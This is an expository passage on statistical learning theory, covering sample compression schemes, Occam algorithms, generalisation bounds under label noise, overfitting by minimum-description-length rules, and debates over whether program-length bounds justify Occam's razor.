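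A standard example uses rectangles in the plane with horizontal and vertical sides. Points inside an unknown rectangle are labelled 1, and points outside it are labelled 0. The compressor keeps the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest of the points labelled 1, and the reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle around them. That rectangle contains every point labelled 1. It also lies within the true rectangle, so it contains no point labelled 0.

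At first sight such a scheme breaks the rule that the learner must fix its code before seeing the data. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, set out why the guarantee survives. Fix in advance the positions of the examples to keep, say the 3rd and the 17th, and also the message. Once the examples in those positions are known, the hypothesis is settled, and the remaining examples are independent of it. They act as a fresh test set, and a hypothesis with a true error above ε passes the test with probability at most exp(−ε(n − k)). The compressor does choose positions and message after seeing the data, so a union bound has to cover all its possible choices. The total probability of failure is at most

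2^ℓ · Σ C(n, i) · exp(−ε(n − i)), summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. With ε = 1 per cent and δ = 0.01, this requires about 1,170 examples for thresholds (k = 1) and about 3,400 for rectangles (k = 4).

The sample compression bound has had mixed results in practice. Langford found that a version of it did not work well for support vector machines, widely used classifiers that seem suited to the bound because their boundaries depend only on the nearest examples. He says a variant does work well for a less common algorithm, the Set Covering machine. He also proved that the sample compression bound, like the program-length bound, is nearly tight for some learning problems.

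### Does successful learning imply compression?

The results so far derive learning from short descriptions. In 1990, Board and Pitt proved a partial converse. If a class has a fast learner, it also has a fast algorithm that compresses the labels, provided that the class is *closed under exception lists*. This means that, given any hypothesis in the class and any finite list of inputs, one can quickly write another hypothesis in the class that differs from the first on exactly those inputs. Keinath-Esmail lists several classes with this property, including decision trees, Boolean circuits, finite automata and arbitrary programs.

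The proof runs the learner on random draws from the n training examples, with a small target error ε. The learner returns a hypothesis that is wrong on at most εn of those examples, and an exception list corrects the mistakes. With 10,000 examples and ε = 1 per cent, there are at most 100 exceptions. If each input takes 30 bits to write down, the list takes about 3,000 bits, compared with 10,000 bits for all the labels.

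A smaller ε means fewer exceptions, but the learner may then run for longer and return a longer hypothesis. Its running time is polynomial in 1/ε, which limits the hypothesis to polynomial length too. If the hypothesis grows like (1/ε)^k, setting ε = n^(−1/(k+1)) makes both the hypothesis and the list of exceptions grow like n^(k/(k+1)), which is slower than n and so gives the kind of compression an Occam algorithm has to achieve.

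Board and Pitt's algorithm fell short of the original definition because it required δ and the size of the target as inputs, and the complexity of its output could increase as δ shrank. Keinath-Esmail removed this dependence in a 2023 paper, revised in 2025. The new algorithm runs the learner as if the target had size y and δ were 1/y, with y about as large as the sample allows. With enough examples, y is larger than both the true size and the true 1/δ, so the learner's guarantee applies.

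Li and colleagues went further by measuring the length of a description for a reader who already knows the target. This reader can label any input, so they can repeat the learner's work from a list of the inputs it saw, then correct the result from a list of the exceptions. Corrections may make the program much longer, but they add little to this description. The converse therefore no longer requires the learner to be fast or the corrected program to be short.

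They also found a substitute for exception lists, which works for any class in which a majority vote of three hypotheses is again a hypothesis in the class. With 10,000 examples, it has three stages:

1. Run the learner on the sample with an error limit of 1 per cent. It makes at most 100 mistakes.
2. Run it again with those mistakes weighted so heavily that getting even one of them wrong would exceed the error limit. The second hypothesis gets them all right and makes fewer than 100 new mistakes elsewhere.
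3. Run it a third time on only the examples that either hypothesis got wrong, with a limit so low that it must get all of them right.

At most one of the three hypotheses is wrong on any example, so the majority is always right. This argument covers threshold circuits, which are networks of units that each compare a weighted sum with a cut-off. Threshold circuits in their usual representation are not closed under exceptions, but one extra unit can take a majority vote. For every class closed under exceptions or majority vote, a learner exists if and only if an Occam algorithm in this broader sense exists.

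### The sample compression conjecture

A class with yes-or-no labels is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Littlestone and Warmuth, who introduced sample compression in 1986, asked whether every such class has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that size O(d), at most a fixed constant times d, is enough. If so, the amount of data a learner must retain would be at most proportional to the quantity that determines how many examples it needs.

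The conjecture holds in many specific cases. Rectangles have d = 4 and need four examples, and *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) shows that one example, even without its label, is enough for every class with d = 1. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) reports that Floyd and Warmuth found classes for which no scheme is smaller than d. They also gave schemes of size log|C| for any finite class C, so the number of examples kept need not be much larger than the number of bits needed to name a hypothesis in C.

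For arbitrary classes, early schemes kept a number of examples that grew with the logarithm of the sample size. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, were the first to remove this dependence, but the size of their scheme was exponential in d. One proposed way to make the size linear in d was to embed each class in a larger class already known to have a small scheme. *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (2024) showed that this approach fails for some classes, because the larger class must have a VC dimension exponential in d.

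In November 2026, Cai and colleagues proved that O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits are enough for every class. A team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 found the result autonomously. The reconstructor in their scheme takes a weighted vote among a limited pool of hypotheses. Most of the retained examples only define this pool, and their labels are not needed. Their inputs divide the class into groups whose members agree on all of those inputs, and w inputs create at most (w + 1)^d groups. The compressor and reconstructor agree on an ordering of the class beforehand, so the first hypothesis in each group can join the pool without being described. A further O(d log d) labelled examples determine the weights.

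The theorem concerns growth rates, and its constants are far too large for practical use. For d = 1, where one example is enough, the proof allows 8,192 rounds, each adding as many as 262,144 examples. Even ignoring the constants, a scheme of nearly quadratic size guarantees learning from roughly d²/ε examples, whereas the best learners need about d/ε.

*Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) confirms that the linear conjecture is still open. Nobody has found a class with yes-or-no labels that needs more than d labelled examples. Chernikov's result is for *proper* schemes, in which the reconstructed hypothesis must belong to the original class. A weighted vote usually does not belong to it, and the best general bound for proper schemes is still exponential in d. With infinitely many possible labels, learning and sample compression are no longer equivalent. Cai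 and colleagues cite a result by Pabbaraju that some learnable classes of this kind have no compression scheme of bounded size, so the number of examples a scheme would have to retain grows with the sample.

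## What happens when the labels are noisy?

A correct rule will not match all of its training data if some of the labels are wrong. If a source flips one label in ten at random, a program that computes the correct rule disagrees with about 1,000 of 10,000 training examples, and its true error, measured on new labels from the same source, is 10 per cent. The noise-free bound does not cover this program, and the learner has to decide how many training errors to accept in return for a shorter program.

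### A bound that allows for mistakes

Only one step of the noise-free proof has to change. That proof used the probability that a bad program fits every example. The new one uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations can stray from its expected value. For a program chosen in advance, the probability that its training error falls short of its true error by ξ or more is at most

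exp(−2nξ²).

The survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the two-sided version, which also covers training errors that are too high and has an extra factor of 2. That factor is why Shalev-Shwartz's formula has ln(2/δ) where the one below has ln(1/δ).

As before, each program h gets the share δ·2^(−|h|) of the permitted failure probability. Setting exp(−2nξ²) equal to this share and solving for ξ gives the margin for h. The union bound and Kraft's inequality then work as they did in the noise-free case, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every program h satisfies

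true error of h ≤ training error of h + √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This bound, called the agnostic bound, holds for any pattern of noise, as long as the examples are independent draws from one source. For a 400-bit program with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, it adds a penalty of 11.9 percentage points to the training error. The noise-free bound for the same program length was 2.8 per cent. Reducing the penalty to one point takes about 1.4 million examples, compared with 28,200 in the noise-free case.

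### Why the rate changes from 1/n to 1/√n

Checking a program that makes no mistakes on the training data takes fewer examples than checking one that makes some. A program with a true error of 1 per cent has less than a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 299 examples, so 299 examples are enough to tell it from a perfect program. Ruling out a true error of 11 per cent when the training error is 10 per cent takes about 2,650 examples at the same 5 per cent threshold, because the training error of a program with 11 per cent true error varies between samples of n examples with a standard deviation of √(0.11 × 0.89/n). Near an error of 50 per cent, detecting the same one-point difference takes about 6,800 examples.

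Halving the difference from one percentage point to half a point doubles the number of training examples needed with clean labels, but roughly quadruples the number needed with noisy ones. With n examples, random variation in the training error shrinks like 1/√n and hides any smaller difference. This variation nearly vanishes when the true error is close to zero, which makes the faster 1/n rate possible.

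Hoeffding's inequality ignores this and allows for as much variation as a coin toss would produce. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) starts from the relative Chernoff bound instead, in which the probability of a shortfall of ξ is at most exp(−nξ²/(2e)) for a program with true error e. Write c for (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is the noise-free bound. The same division of δ among programs then gives

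true error ≤ training error + c + √(c² + 2c × training error).

Theorists call this the Bernstein form. With no training errors, the penalty is 2c, which shrinks like 1/n. When the training error is much larger than c, the square-root term dominates and the penalty shrinks like 1/√n.

A still tighter version limits the relative entropy between the training error a and the true error b. When b is at least as large as a, the bound is a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ c. This version uses the same division of δ, and *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) credits it to Langford. If a is zero, it gives the exact form of the noise-free bound, b ≤ 1 − 2^(−(|h| + log₂(1/δ))/n).

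The table gives the penalty in percentage points for a 400-bit program with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01.

| Training error | Square-root form | Bernstein form | Relative-entropy form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.9 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 11.9 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 11.9 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 11.9 | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 11.9 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

The relative-entropy form is never looser than the other two, but no simple formula solves it for the true error, so most proofs use one of the others.

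### Competing with every program

Let h* be any program in the language. SRM's choice has a true error no higher than its own bound, and its bound is no higher than that of h*, because SRM minimises the bound. The training error of h* is also close to its true error, by Hoeffding's inequality for a single program fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, therefore,

true error of SRM's program ≤ true error of h* + √( (|h*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

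If h* is a 400-bit program with a true error of 10 per cent, then with probability at least 99 per cent (δ = 0.01), SRM returns a program with a true error of at most 23.4 per cent given 10,000 examples, or 11.3 per cent given a million. SRM does not require h* or its length as an input.

The guarantee holds for every h* at once, and the h* that gives the best bound depends on the number of examples. Suppose the language also contains a 4,000-bit program with a true error of 5 per cent. The 400-bit program gives the better guarantee below about 258,000 examples, because the longer program's length penalty outweighs its greater accuracy, and the longer program gives the better guarantee above that number. Manoj and Srebro state the guarantee in the Bernstein form, where the excess over the true error L of h* is of order |h*|/n + √(L·|h*|/n), so the noise term shrinks to zero as L does.

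Low error on noisy labels is useful only if it goes with low error on the correct ones. When the source flips every label with the same probability η, a program that is wrong on a share e of the correct labels disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)e of the noisy ones. The programs therefore rank in the same order on both sets of labels, as Diochnos explains. With η = 0.10, a perfect program has an error of 10 per cent on noisy labels, and a program that is wrong on 5 per cent of the correct labels has 14 per cent. With η = 0.40, the five-point difference between these programs on the correct labels shrinks to one point on the noisy ones, and the learner needs roughly 25 times as many examples to detect it as to detect a five-point difference.

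Diochnos distinguishes this kind of noise from malicious noise, in which an adversary may alter the inputs as well as the labels. He proves that even a modest number of poisoned examples can make a learner that minimises training error choose an extremely bad hypothesis.

### What if the learner insists on a perfect fit?

The shortest-fitting-program rule must fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. Manoj and Srebro worked out how much this harms generalisation. They assume that the same input never appears with two different labels, because no program could fit both.

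One way to fit noisy labels is to take a good program h and add a list of the inputs whose labels were flipped. With 10,000 examples, 10 per cent noise and 30-bit inputs, this list has 1,000 entries and takes 30,000 bits. The full list of labels takes only 10,000 bits, so a much shorter program should exist. It has to reproduce the flipped labels, but it doesn't have to store the inputs where they occur.

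The number of bits needed to record the flips depends on the binary entropy, H(L) = −L log₂ L − (1 − L) log₂(1 − L), where L is the noise rate. For L = 0.10, it is 0.469 bits per example. Manoj and Srebro get the program down to almost n·H(L) bits, 4,690 in this case, plus the length of h. Their construction uses a *seeded hash*, a fixed function that takes a seed and an input and returns a bit that looks random:

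1. Design the hash to return 1 on about 10 per cent of inputs, whatever the seed. A 1 means "reverse the prediction of h".
2. For any one seed, the probability that the hash returns 1 on exactly the flipped examples and 0 on all the others is L^(Ln)·(1 − L)^((1−L)n), which equals 2^(−n·H(L)).
3. With slightly more than 2^(n·H(L)) seeds to choose from, at least one gives the right pattern. Naming it takes slightly more than n·H(L) bits.
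4. The final program contains h, this seed and a description of the hash.

The hash also needs a short description, but nobody knows an explicit formula for one that works on every sample. Manoj and Srebro prove that a suitable function exists by showing that a randomly chosen one works with positive probability. They then describe it as the first suitable function in a list of all functions of the right size. A program of constant length can find this function, although its running time is doubly exponential. The construction adds only a constant, the logarithm of the number of leading bits needed to tell the inputs apart, and a few multiples of log n.

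On new inputs, the hash does harm. It still reverses about 10 per cent of the predictions of h, but these reversals no longer have anything to do with the noise. The program makes a mistake if the source flips the label and the hash does not reverse the prediction, or the other way round. Each case has probability L(1 − L), so the true error is

2L(1 − L),

or 0.18 for L = 0.10. The list of exceptions would have kept the error near 0.10, since new inputs would rarely be on it, but the rule rejects the list because it is longer.

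The construction shows only that one short program behaves like this, and the shortest one might not. Manoj and Srebro rule that out by counting information. Any program that fits the sample must contain n·H(L) bits of information about the flips, and the shortest one has few bits left over. It therefore cannot store much about which inputs were in the sample, so it must behave much the same on new inputs as on old ones. It disagrees with the correct rule at a rate of L on the sample, so it must disagree at a rate close to L on new inputs too. If the noise is random and some program computes the correct rule, the error on new noisy labels tends to 2L(1 − L) as the sample grows.

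If the noise depends on the input, Manoj and Srebro prove an upper bound on the limiting error rather than its exact value. The shortest fitting program has at most about n·H(L) bits, where L is the true error of the best program. Substituting that length into the exact noise-free bound shows that the limiting error is at most 1 − 2^(−H(L)), which is below 1/2 whenever L is. For L = 0.10 this upper bound is about 0.28, while SRM's error tends to 0.10 or less in both cases.

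Nobody knows whether the true error of the shortest fitting program can exceed 2L(1 − L) in the limit, where L is the true error of the best program. For some sources it is well below that. Suppose 80 per cent of inputs always have correct labels and the labels of the rest are coin tosses. The best program then has a true error of 0.10, which makes 2L(1 − L) equal to 0.18, but the shortest fitting program's error also tends to 0.10, because any prediction on a coin-toss input is wrong half the time. If instead 60 per cent of inputs are clean and the source randomly flips a quarter of the labels on the rest, the best program's error is still 0.10, but the shortest fitting program's error tends to 0.15.

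Program length alone cannot give a lower ceiling on the error. Suppose the source labels every input 0. A learner designed to generalise badly can search for a seed that makes the hash return 0 on the whole sample and 1 on 28 per cent of new inputs. The seed takes about 0.47n bits, the same length as before, and the true error is 0.28. A proof of a lower ceiling would have to use some property of the shortest program besides its length.

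This kind of overfitting is called *tempered*, meaning that the error is above the best possible but still better than guessing. The result depends on a universal language, in which a program can search for the hash and use it. It does not extend to the rule that chooses the fastest program that fits, because searching for the hash is slow.

### How a two-part code can stay wrong

The two-part code rule minimises roughly |h| + n·H(training error), so it can accept some training errors in exchange for a shorter hypothesis. This trade-off does not always prevent overfitting, although Grünwald named automatic protection against overfitting as one of the attractions of MDL methods in 2007. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007), published the same year, describes a learning problem in which the rule never stops overfitting,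 however much data it gets.

Their language contains one good program and an infinite list of bad ones. As in Langford's earlier construction, each program outputs its own feature of the input. Suppose the good program has a true error of 0.20 and each bad one has a true error of 0.35. The source makes 70 per cent of examples hard and the rest easy. All the bad programs are right on easy examples. On hard ones, each is wrong with probability one half, independently of the others.

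A sample of 10,000 examples contains about 7,000 hard ones, and a given bad program guesses them all correctly with probability 2^(−7,000). One of the first 2^7,000 or so bad programs in the list probably guesses them all correctly. Its position takes about 7,000 bits to write down, if the code for positions is efficient.

| | Good program | Lucky bad program |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.20 | 0.35 |
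| Training errors | about 2,000 | 0 |
| Program length in bits | about 10 | about 7,000 |
| Bits to list the errors | about 7,200 | 0 |
| Two-part total in bits | about 7,200 | about 7,000 |
| SRM bound, δ = 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The two-part code selects the bad program. It would do the same with a million examples, because both totals grow in proportion to n, to about 722,000 bits for the good program and 700,000 for the bad one. A bad program with true error e costs about 2en bits, so the code can select it over a good program with true error L whenever e is below H(L)/2. The gap between the two errors can be largest at L = 0.20, where e can be as high as 0.36.

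SRM avoids the problem because it does not trade one bit of program for one bit of error list. A program whose length is a fixed fraction of n carries the same penalty as n grows, and the agnostic bound ensures that this penalty is large enough to cover the program's true error. Grünwald and Langford prove that, for every source and every prior that gives each program positive weight, SRM's error approaches that of the best program.

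The two-part code fails here because it counts bits according to a false model of the data. Using n·H(L) bits to list the errors is efficient if some program in the language is correct apart from label flips that occur at a constant rate, whatever the input. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if it does not contain the true distribution. In this problem, the features of the bad programs carry information that the good program does not use. All the bad programs agree on the easy examples, so someone who looked at many features could recognise those examples and label them all correctly. Using the good program only on the hard examples would cut the error from 0.20 to 0.14, but no single program in the language does this.

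The two-part code can also fail under milder misspecification. Grünwald and Langford change the problem so that the good program errs only on hard examples, at a rate of 2 in 7. No predictor can then do better, even with access to every feature. The remaining difference in noise rate between easy and hard examples is still enough to make the two-part code fail.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. Grünwald and Langford concede that nobody is likely to meet this exact problem, but point out that modellers seldom know how noise depends on the input, so misspecified models are common. Their result holds even when the best program is drawn at random from the learner's own prior, so it does not depend on a badly chosen prior. A Bayesian who averages over all programs instead of picking one can also fail, with an error of nearly 0.26 when the best program's error is 0.20. Grünwald and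 Langford asked three Bayesians how they would turn such classifiers into probability distributions, and all three chose the conversion that leads to the failure.

The failure requires a language with infinite VC dimension. With a finite list of N programs, it affects only samples smaller than about log N. The failure also depends on the code for positions. The simple integer code, which takes about 2 log₂ k bits for the number k, doubles the bits needed to encode the bad programs, so the learner can choose them only if their error is below H(L)/4. That removes the problem at L = 0.20, but at L = 0.01 the learner can still have twice the error of the best program. In the 2004 version, Grünwald and Langford warn that there are many forms of MDL and that their result covers only the two-part form often used for classification.

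### Changing the weight on length

The two-part code gives too little weight to program length, which raises the question of how much would be enough. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, multiply the length by a weight λ and minimise

λ|h| + n·H(training error)

over programs with a training error of at most 1/2. Setting λ = 1 gives the two-part code. As λ approaches 0, the rule approaches the choice of the shortest program that fits. For each λ, they found the largest limiting error that any source and any language can cause when some program of fixed length has a true error of L.

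For λ between 0 and 1, a simple calculation gives the answer. Make each bad program wrong with probability e, independently on every example. One of the first (1 − e)^(−n) or so then fits the whole sample, at a cost of λn·log₂(1/(1 − e)). The good program costs about n·H(L), so the bad one is cheaper whenever

e < 1 − 2^(−H(L)/λ).

The limiting error cannot be higher than this. The chosen program's value on the minimised objective is no higher than the good program's. If the chosen program fits the training data perfectly, it therefore has at most about n·H(L)/λ bits, and the exact noise-free bound gives the same expression for the limiting error. Zhu and Srebro use the relative-entropy bound to show that the error cannot be higher for a program that makes some training errors. At λ = 1 and L = 0.10, the worst case is 0.28, higher than the 0.23 that Grünwald and Langford's construction achieves.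 This result is the first proof that the two-part code's error has an upper bound less than 1/2.

When λ is above 1, the worst bad program no longer fits the training data perfectly. At λ = 2, for example, it has a training error of about 4 per cent and a true error of 17 per cent. The table gives worst-case limits for L = 0.10, calculated from Zhu and Srebro's formulas.

| Weight λ | Worst-case limiting error |
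|---|---|
| approaches 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| grows like √n | 0.10 |
| grows like n, above 10n | 0.50 |

The limit of 1 in the top row means the learner can be wrong on almost every new example. With almost no weight on length, it will go down the list until it finds a program that fits, even if each program there is wrong 99 per cent of the time. Manoj and Srebro's ceiling of 0.28 for the shortest fitting program is much lower because a universal language always has a fairly short program that memorises the noise. In an arbitrary language, the only programs that fit may be bad ones that fit by luck.

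No fixed weight is enough to reach the best error. At λ = 1 the ratio of the worst-case error to L even grows without limit as the noise becomes rare: it is 2.8 at L = 0.10 and about 8 at L = 0.001. The weight has to increase with the sample. Zhu and Srebro's bound on the excess error has one term of order 1/λ, from overfitting, and another of order λ(|h*| + log₂ n)/n, from putting too much weight on length. The two balance at

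λ = √( n / (|h*| + log₂ n) ),

which is about 5 for a 400-bit program with 10,000 examples and about 49 with a million. The learner does not know |h*|, but any weight proportional to √n makes the excess error shrink at a rate of about 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. SRM strikes roughly this balance.

A weight λ that grows in proportion to n can be as harmful as one that is too small. Suppose a language has two programs, and the better one has a prior of 0.1 while the worse one has 0.9. The worse program's code is then 3.2 bits shorter. At λ = 10n, that difference counts for 32n bits, but listing a program's errors never takes more than n bits, so the learner returns the worse program whatever the data. The effect of weights between n/log n and 10n remains unresolved.

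### When the model is correct

The sources in these worst cases are all misspecified. If instead some program h* in the language is correct except for label flips at a constant rate, the two-part code eventually finds a program as good as h*. This follows from the classical theory in *Minimum complexity density estimation* (Barron and Cover, 1991), which treats hypotheses as probability distributions.

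No code can beat the true distribution by much except by luck. The probability that a wrong program of length |h| has a smaller total than h* is at most about 2^(|h*| − |h|). Suppose h* has 10 bits and all the programs longer than some length K have a combined weight of 2^(−20). The probability that any of them beats h* is then at most about 1 in 1,000. Only finitely many programs have length K or less, and with enough data h* will beat all of those with a higher true error. This argument doesn't apply to Grünwald and Langford's lucky programs because their source is not the one the code assumes, so 7,000 bits can describe labels for which the good program needs 7,200.

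Barron and Cover also studied how fast the learned distribution approaches the true one. They measured this with an *index of resolvability*, which Barron and Cover give in its corrected form as the minimum over all distributions q in the language of

L(q)/n + D(p‖q).

Here L(q) is the number of bits needed to describe q, and D(p‖q) is the relative entropy between the true distribution p and q. A short but inaccurate description can give the lowest value when n is small, but a longer, more accurate one replaces it as n grows. If p has a finite description, the index is at most L(p)/n, which falls to zero as n grows. The index bounds the rate of convergence if the codewords are somewhat longer than Kraft's inequality requires. This extra length has much the same effect as a weight λ above 1. In 2006, Zhang improved some of these classical results and derived bounds for finite samples.

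At λ = 1, the two-part code has no such uniform rate. The argument above depends on K, the length beyond which the remaining programs have negligible weight, and the designer of the language can make K arbitrarily large. For any fixed language and source, the error tends to L as n grows. Zhu and Srebro point out that if the language and source may change with n, the limiting worst-case error is strictly above L, even with purely random label noise. It is at most 2L(1 − L), or 0.18 for L = 0.10, and they leave open whether it can be that high.

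## Does the bound justify preferring simpler hypotheses?

Blumer and his co-authors named their 1987 paper after Occam's razor and offered their theorem as support for it. They wrote that the razor "produces hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations" (quoted in Sterkenburg 2024, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). Textbooks have repeated the claim, and several statisticians and philosophers have attacked it. These critics accept the theorem but deny that it has much to do with simplicity.

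Someone who prefers simple hypotheses might be relying on any of three claims:

- Simple theories are more likely to be true.
- Simple theories predict better than complicated ones.
- When a short program fits a large sample, the fit is evidence that its error is low.

The program-length bound supports the claim about evidence but has no bearing on truth. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) points out that a learner can sometimes predict better with a model it knows to be wrong, because fitting the correct one would take too much data. The rounded version of the million-digit threshold is a mild example, since the rule is false but almost never errs if the inputs are evenly spread. Most of the dispute is about whether simple theories predict better.

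### Few hypotheses or simple ones?

Shalizi argues that the proof works because there are few short programs, and that their simplicity plays no part. To show this, he builds a small set of enormously long programs that has the same kind of guarantee. Put all possible rules in a list, so that each has a serial number. Before seeing the n examples, keep only the rules whose serial number is

m^(m^m), where m is a prime number no larger than n.

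There are about n/ln n such primes. By the union bound, the probability that any rule in the set with a true error of e or more fits all n examples is at most about

(n/ln n)·(1 − e)^n.

This goes to zero as n grows, however small e is. With 10,000 examples there are 1,229 primes, and at δ = 0.01 any rule in the set that fits the examples has a true error of at most 0.12 per cent.

If the list runs from short programs to long ones, the program with serial number N has about log₂ N bits. The program for m = 3 has about 43 bits, for m = 5 about 7,300, for m = 7 about 2.3 million and for m = 11 nearly a trillion. With 10,000 examples, the ordinary length bound is already vacuous at 7,300 bits, so it is vacuous for all but two of the 1,229 programs.

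The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the same point in 1978, nine years before the theorem appeared. He linked the credibility of a hypothesis to the complexity of the language it came from, but added, in a passage Sterkenburg quotes, that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results.

One reply is that the members of any small set have short names. Eleven bits are enough to number Shalizi's 1,229 rules. "The rule with serial number 7^(7^7)" is a short description of a program with 2.3 million bits, and a short program can calculate the serial number, reconstruct the long program and run it. Every rule in the set therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity in a universal language. Ming Li, a co-author of *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, gave a similar reply on a mailing list in 2024, after Leuenberger (2024)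 asked about a similar objection in *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*. Li wrote that if someone favours a few "complex" hypotheses, those hypotheses must have low Kolmogorov complexity because there are only a few of them. Shalizi also says that a random set of numbers up to n would work as well as the primes. The reply also applies to that version, because naming a number up to 10,000 takes at most 14 bits.

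Li's reply does not cover every small set of hypotheses. Suppose that, before seeing any data, someone fills 1,024 lookup tables with a million coin tosses each and considers no other hypotheses. Nearly all these tables have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but the union bound treats each as a 10-bit program and guarantees an error of at most 0.12 per cent for any table that fits 10,000 examples. The tables are short only in a language that has them built in, and an interpreter for that language would be about a billion bits long. Li's reply is therefore correct for these tables only if the length of the set's description is not counted.

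The proof needs hypotheses with short codewords in some language fixed beforehand, and that language need not match anyone's idea of simplicity. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David introduce the bound in their textbook as a formal justification of Occam's razor, but write a few pages later that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". Sterkenburg describes this as a self-correction in a second paper, dated October 2025 and also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*.

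Length has one advantage over an arbitrary preference. Few codewords are short, so a limit on length leaves a small set of hypotheses. Shalizi asks why choosing the simplest theory should work better than choosing the one whose statement contains the fewest letter e's. A limit on e's would never leave a small set, because infinitely many statements contain no e. But any other ordering that puts finitely many hypotheses at each level could work as well as length.

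### Short in one language, long in another

Suppose two analysts study the same 1,000 patient records to predict which patients will return to hospital. The first analyst's programming language has a built-in kidney score, and the second's has a built-in heart score. Defining either score in the language that lacks it takes 3,000 bits, or about 375 characters. One rule uses the kidney score and takes 50 bits in the first language and 3,050 in the second. Another uses the heart score and takes 3,050 bits in the first language and 50 in the second. Both rules fit all the records. The table gives the bounds for δ = 0.01.

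| Examples | Bound at 50 bits | Bound at 3,050 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 212% (vacuous) |
| 10,000 | 0.39% | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0039% | 0.21% |

With 1,000 records, each analyst has a useful guarantee for one rule and none for the other. With a million records, the choice of language changes the bound by only a fifth of a percentage point. The longer version's bound is still 54 times as high, because the invariance theorem limits the difference between the two lengths but not their ratio.

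The two analysts prefer different rules, but their guarantees do not conflict, because a vacuous bound for a rule is not evidence against it. If both analysts fixed their languages in advance, then with probability at least 98 per cent both rules have true errors of at most 3.9 per cent, so they disagree on at most 7.9 per cent of new patients.

The analysts could also have combined their languages, using one extra bit to identify which language follows. Each rule would then take 51 bits, with a bound of 4.0 per cent. Combining a thousand languages adds only 10 bits to each rule, so an arbitrary choice among languages thought of beforehand need not weaken the bound much.

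In the extreme case, a language can give one favourite rule the codeword 0 and put a 1 in front of every other codeword. Every other codeword becomes one bit longer, and with 1,000 examples the favourite's bound is 0.53 per cent. This is legitimate if the favourite was chosen before seeing the data. A rule chosen in advance that then gets 1,000 random examples right has strong support, however complicated it is.

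Kolmogorov complexity removes the dependence on the choice of language only up to a constant, and only for shortest programs, which no method can find in general. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) reports that the philosopher Sven Neth described this as a dilemma in 2023. Practical prediction has to use computable approximations, while the standard answer to language dependence relies on the uncomputable ideal.

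Keinath-Esmail and Louis do not regard dependence on the language as a flaw, because what a learner can learn quickly also depends on how it writes its hypotheses. Suppose a rule gives the label 1 when every condition in at least one of three lists holds. Finding a rule in this form that fits a sample is NP-hard. The same function can be written as a set of requirements, each met when any one of three conditions holds, and a fast algorithm can find a fitting rule in that form. If each list has five conditions, the first form names 15 conditions and the second may need 125 requirements, so in this case the longer form is easier to learn.

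### Turing machines and circuits

In *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022) work out how much the choice of language can change the number of examples a learner needs. They compare the shortest-fitting-program rule in two languages, programs for a universal Turing machine and Boolean circuits, which are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Their results for circuits also hold for the simplest neural networks, in which no weight is used twice. They ignore the time it takes to find the shortest program.

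Switching from circuits to Turing machines weakens the provable guarantee by at most a constant factor, because a Turing machine program can include an interpreter for circuits. Switching the other way can weaken it far more. A circuit has no loops and accepts inputs of only one length, so circuits are not a universal language and the invariance theorem does not apply to them.

Parity shows the difference between describing hypotheses as Turing machines and describing them as circuits. The label is 1 if a b-bit input has an odd number of 1s. A short loop computes parity for inputs of any length, so the number of examples sufficient for the Turing-machine learner does not grow with b. A circuit has to connect all b inputs, so for b = 1,000 it needs at least 999 two-input gates, and listing their connections takes about 20,000 bits.

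If the sample is much smaller than b, some circuit that is smaller than the correct one and ignores at least one input bit will fit it, and the rule will choose such a circuit. Flipping the ignored bit reverses the correct label but leaves the prediction unchanged, so the circuit is wrong on exactly half of all inputs. The number of examples the circuit learner needs therefore grows almost in proportion to b, or faster.

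With no limit on running time, the gap can reach the order of 2^b/b. Pinon and colleagues target the first function, in a list of all functions of b bits, that no small circuit approximates well. A program of fixed length can find it by searching the list, but the search is too slow to be practical.

For Turing machines that must run in polynomial time, nobody knows whether the gap can grow faster than in proportion to b. If the gap cannot grow that fast, P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast algorithm. Using the length bound to prove that it can would show that some problem with a fast algorithm needs circuits whose size grows faster than its input. When Pinon and colleagues wrote their paper, complexity theorists had been trying and failing for years to prove results of that kind.

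These results give a reason to prefer a universal language to a restricted one, because the possible loss is a constant and the possible gain is large, but no reason to prefer one universal language to another.

### Anti-Occam algorithms

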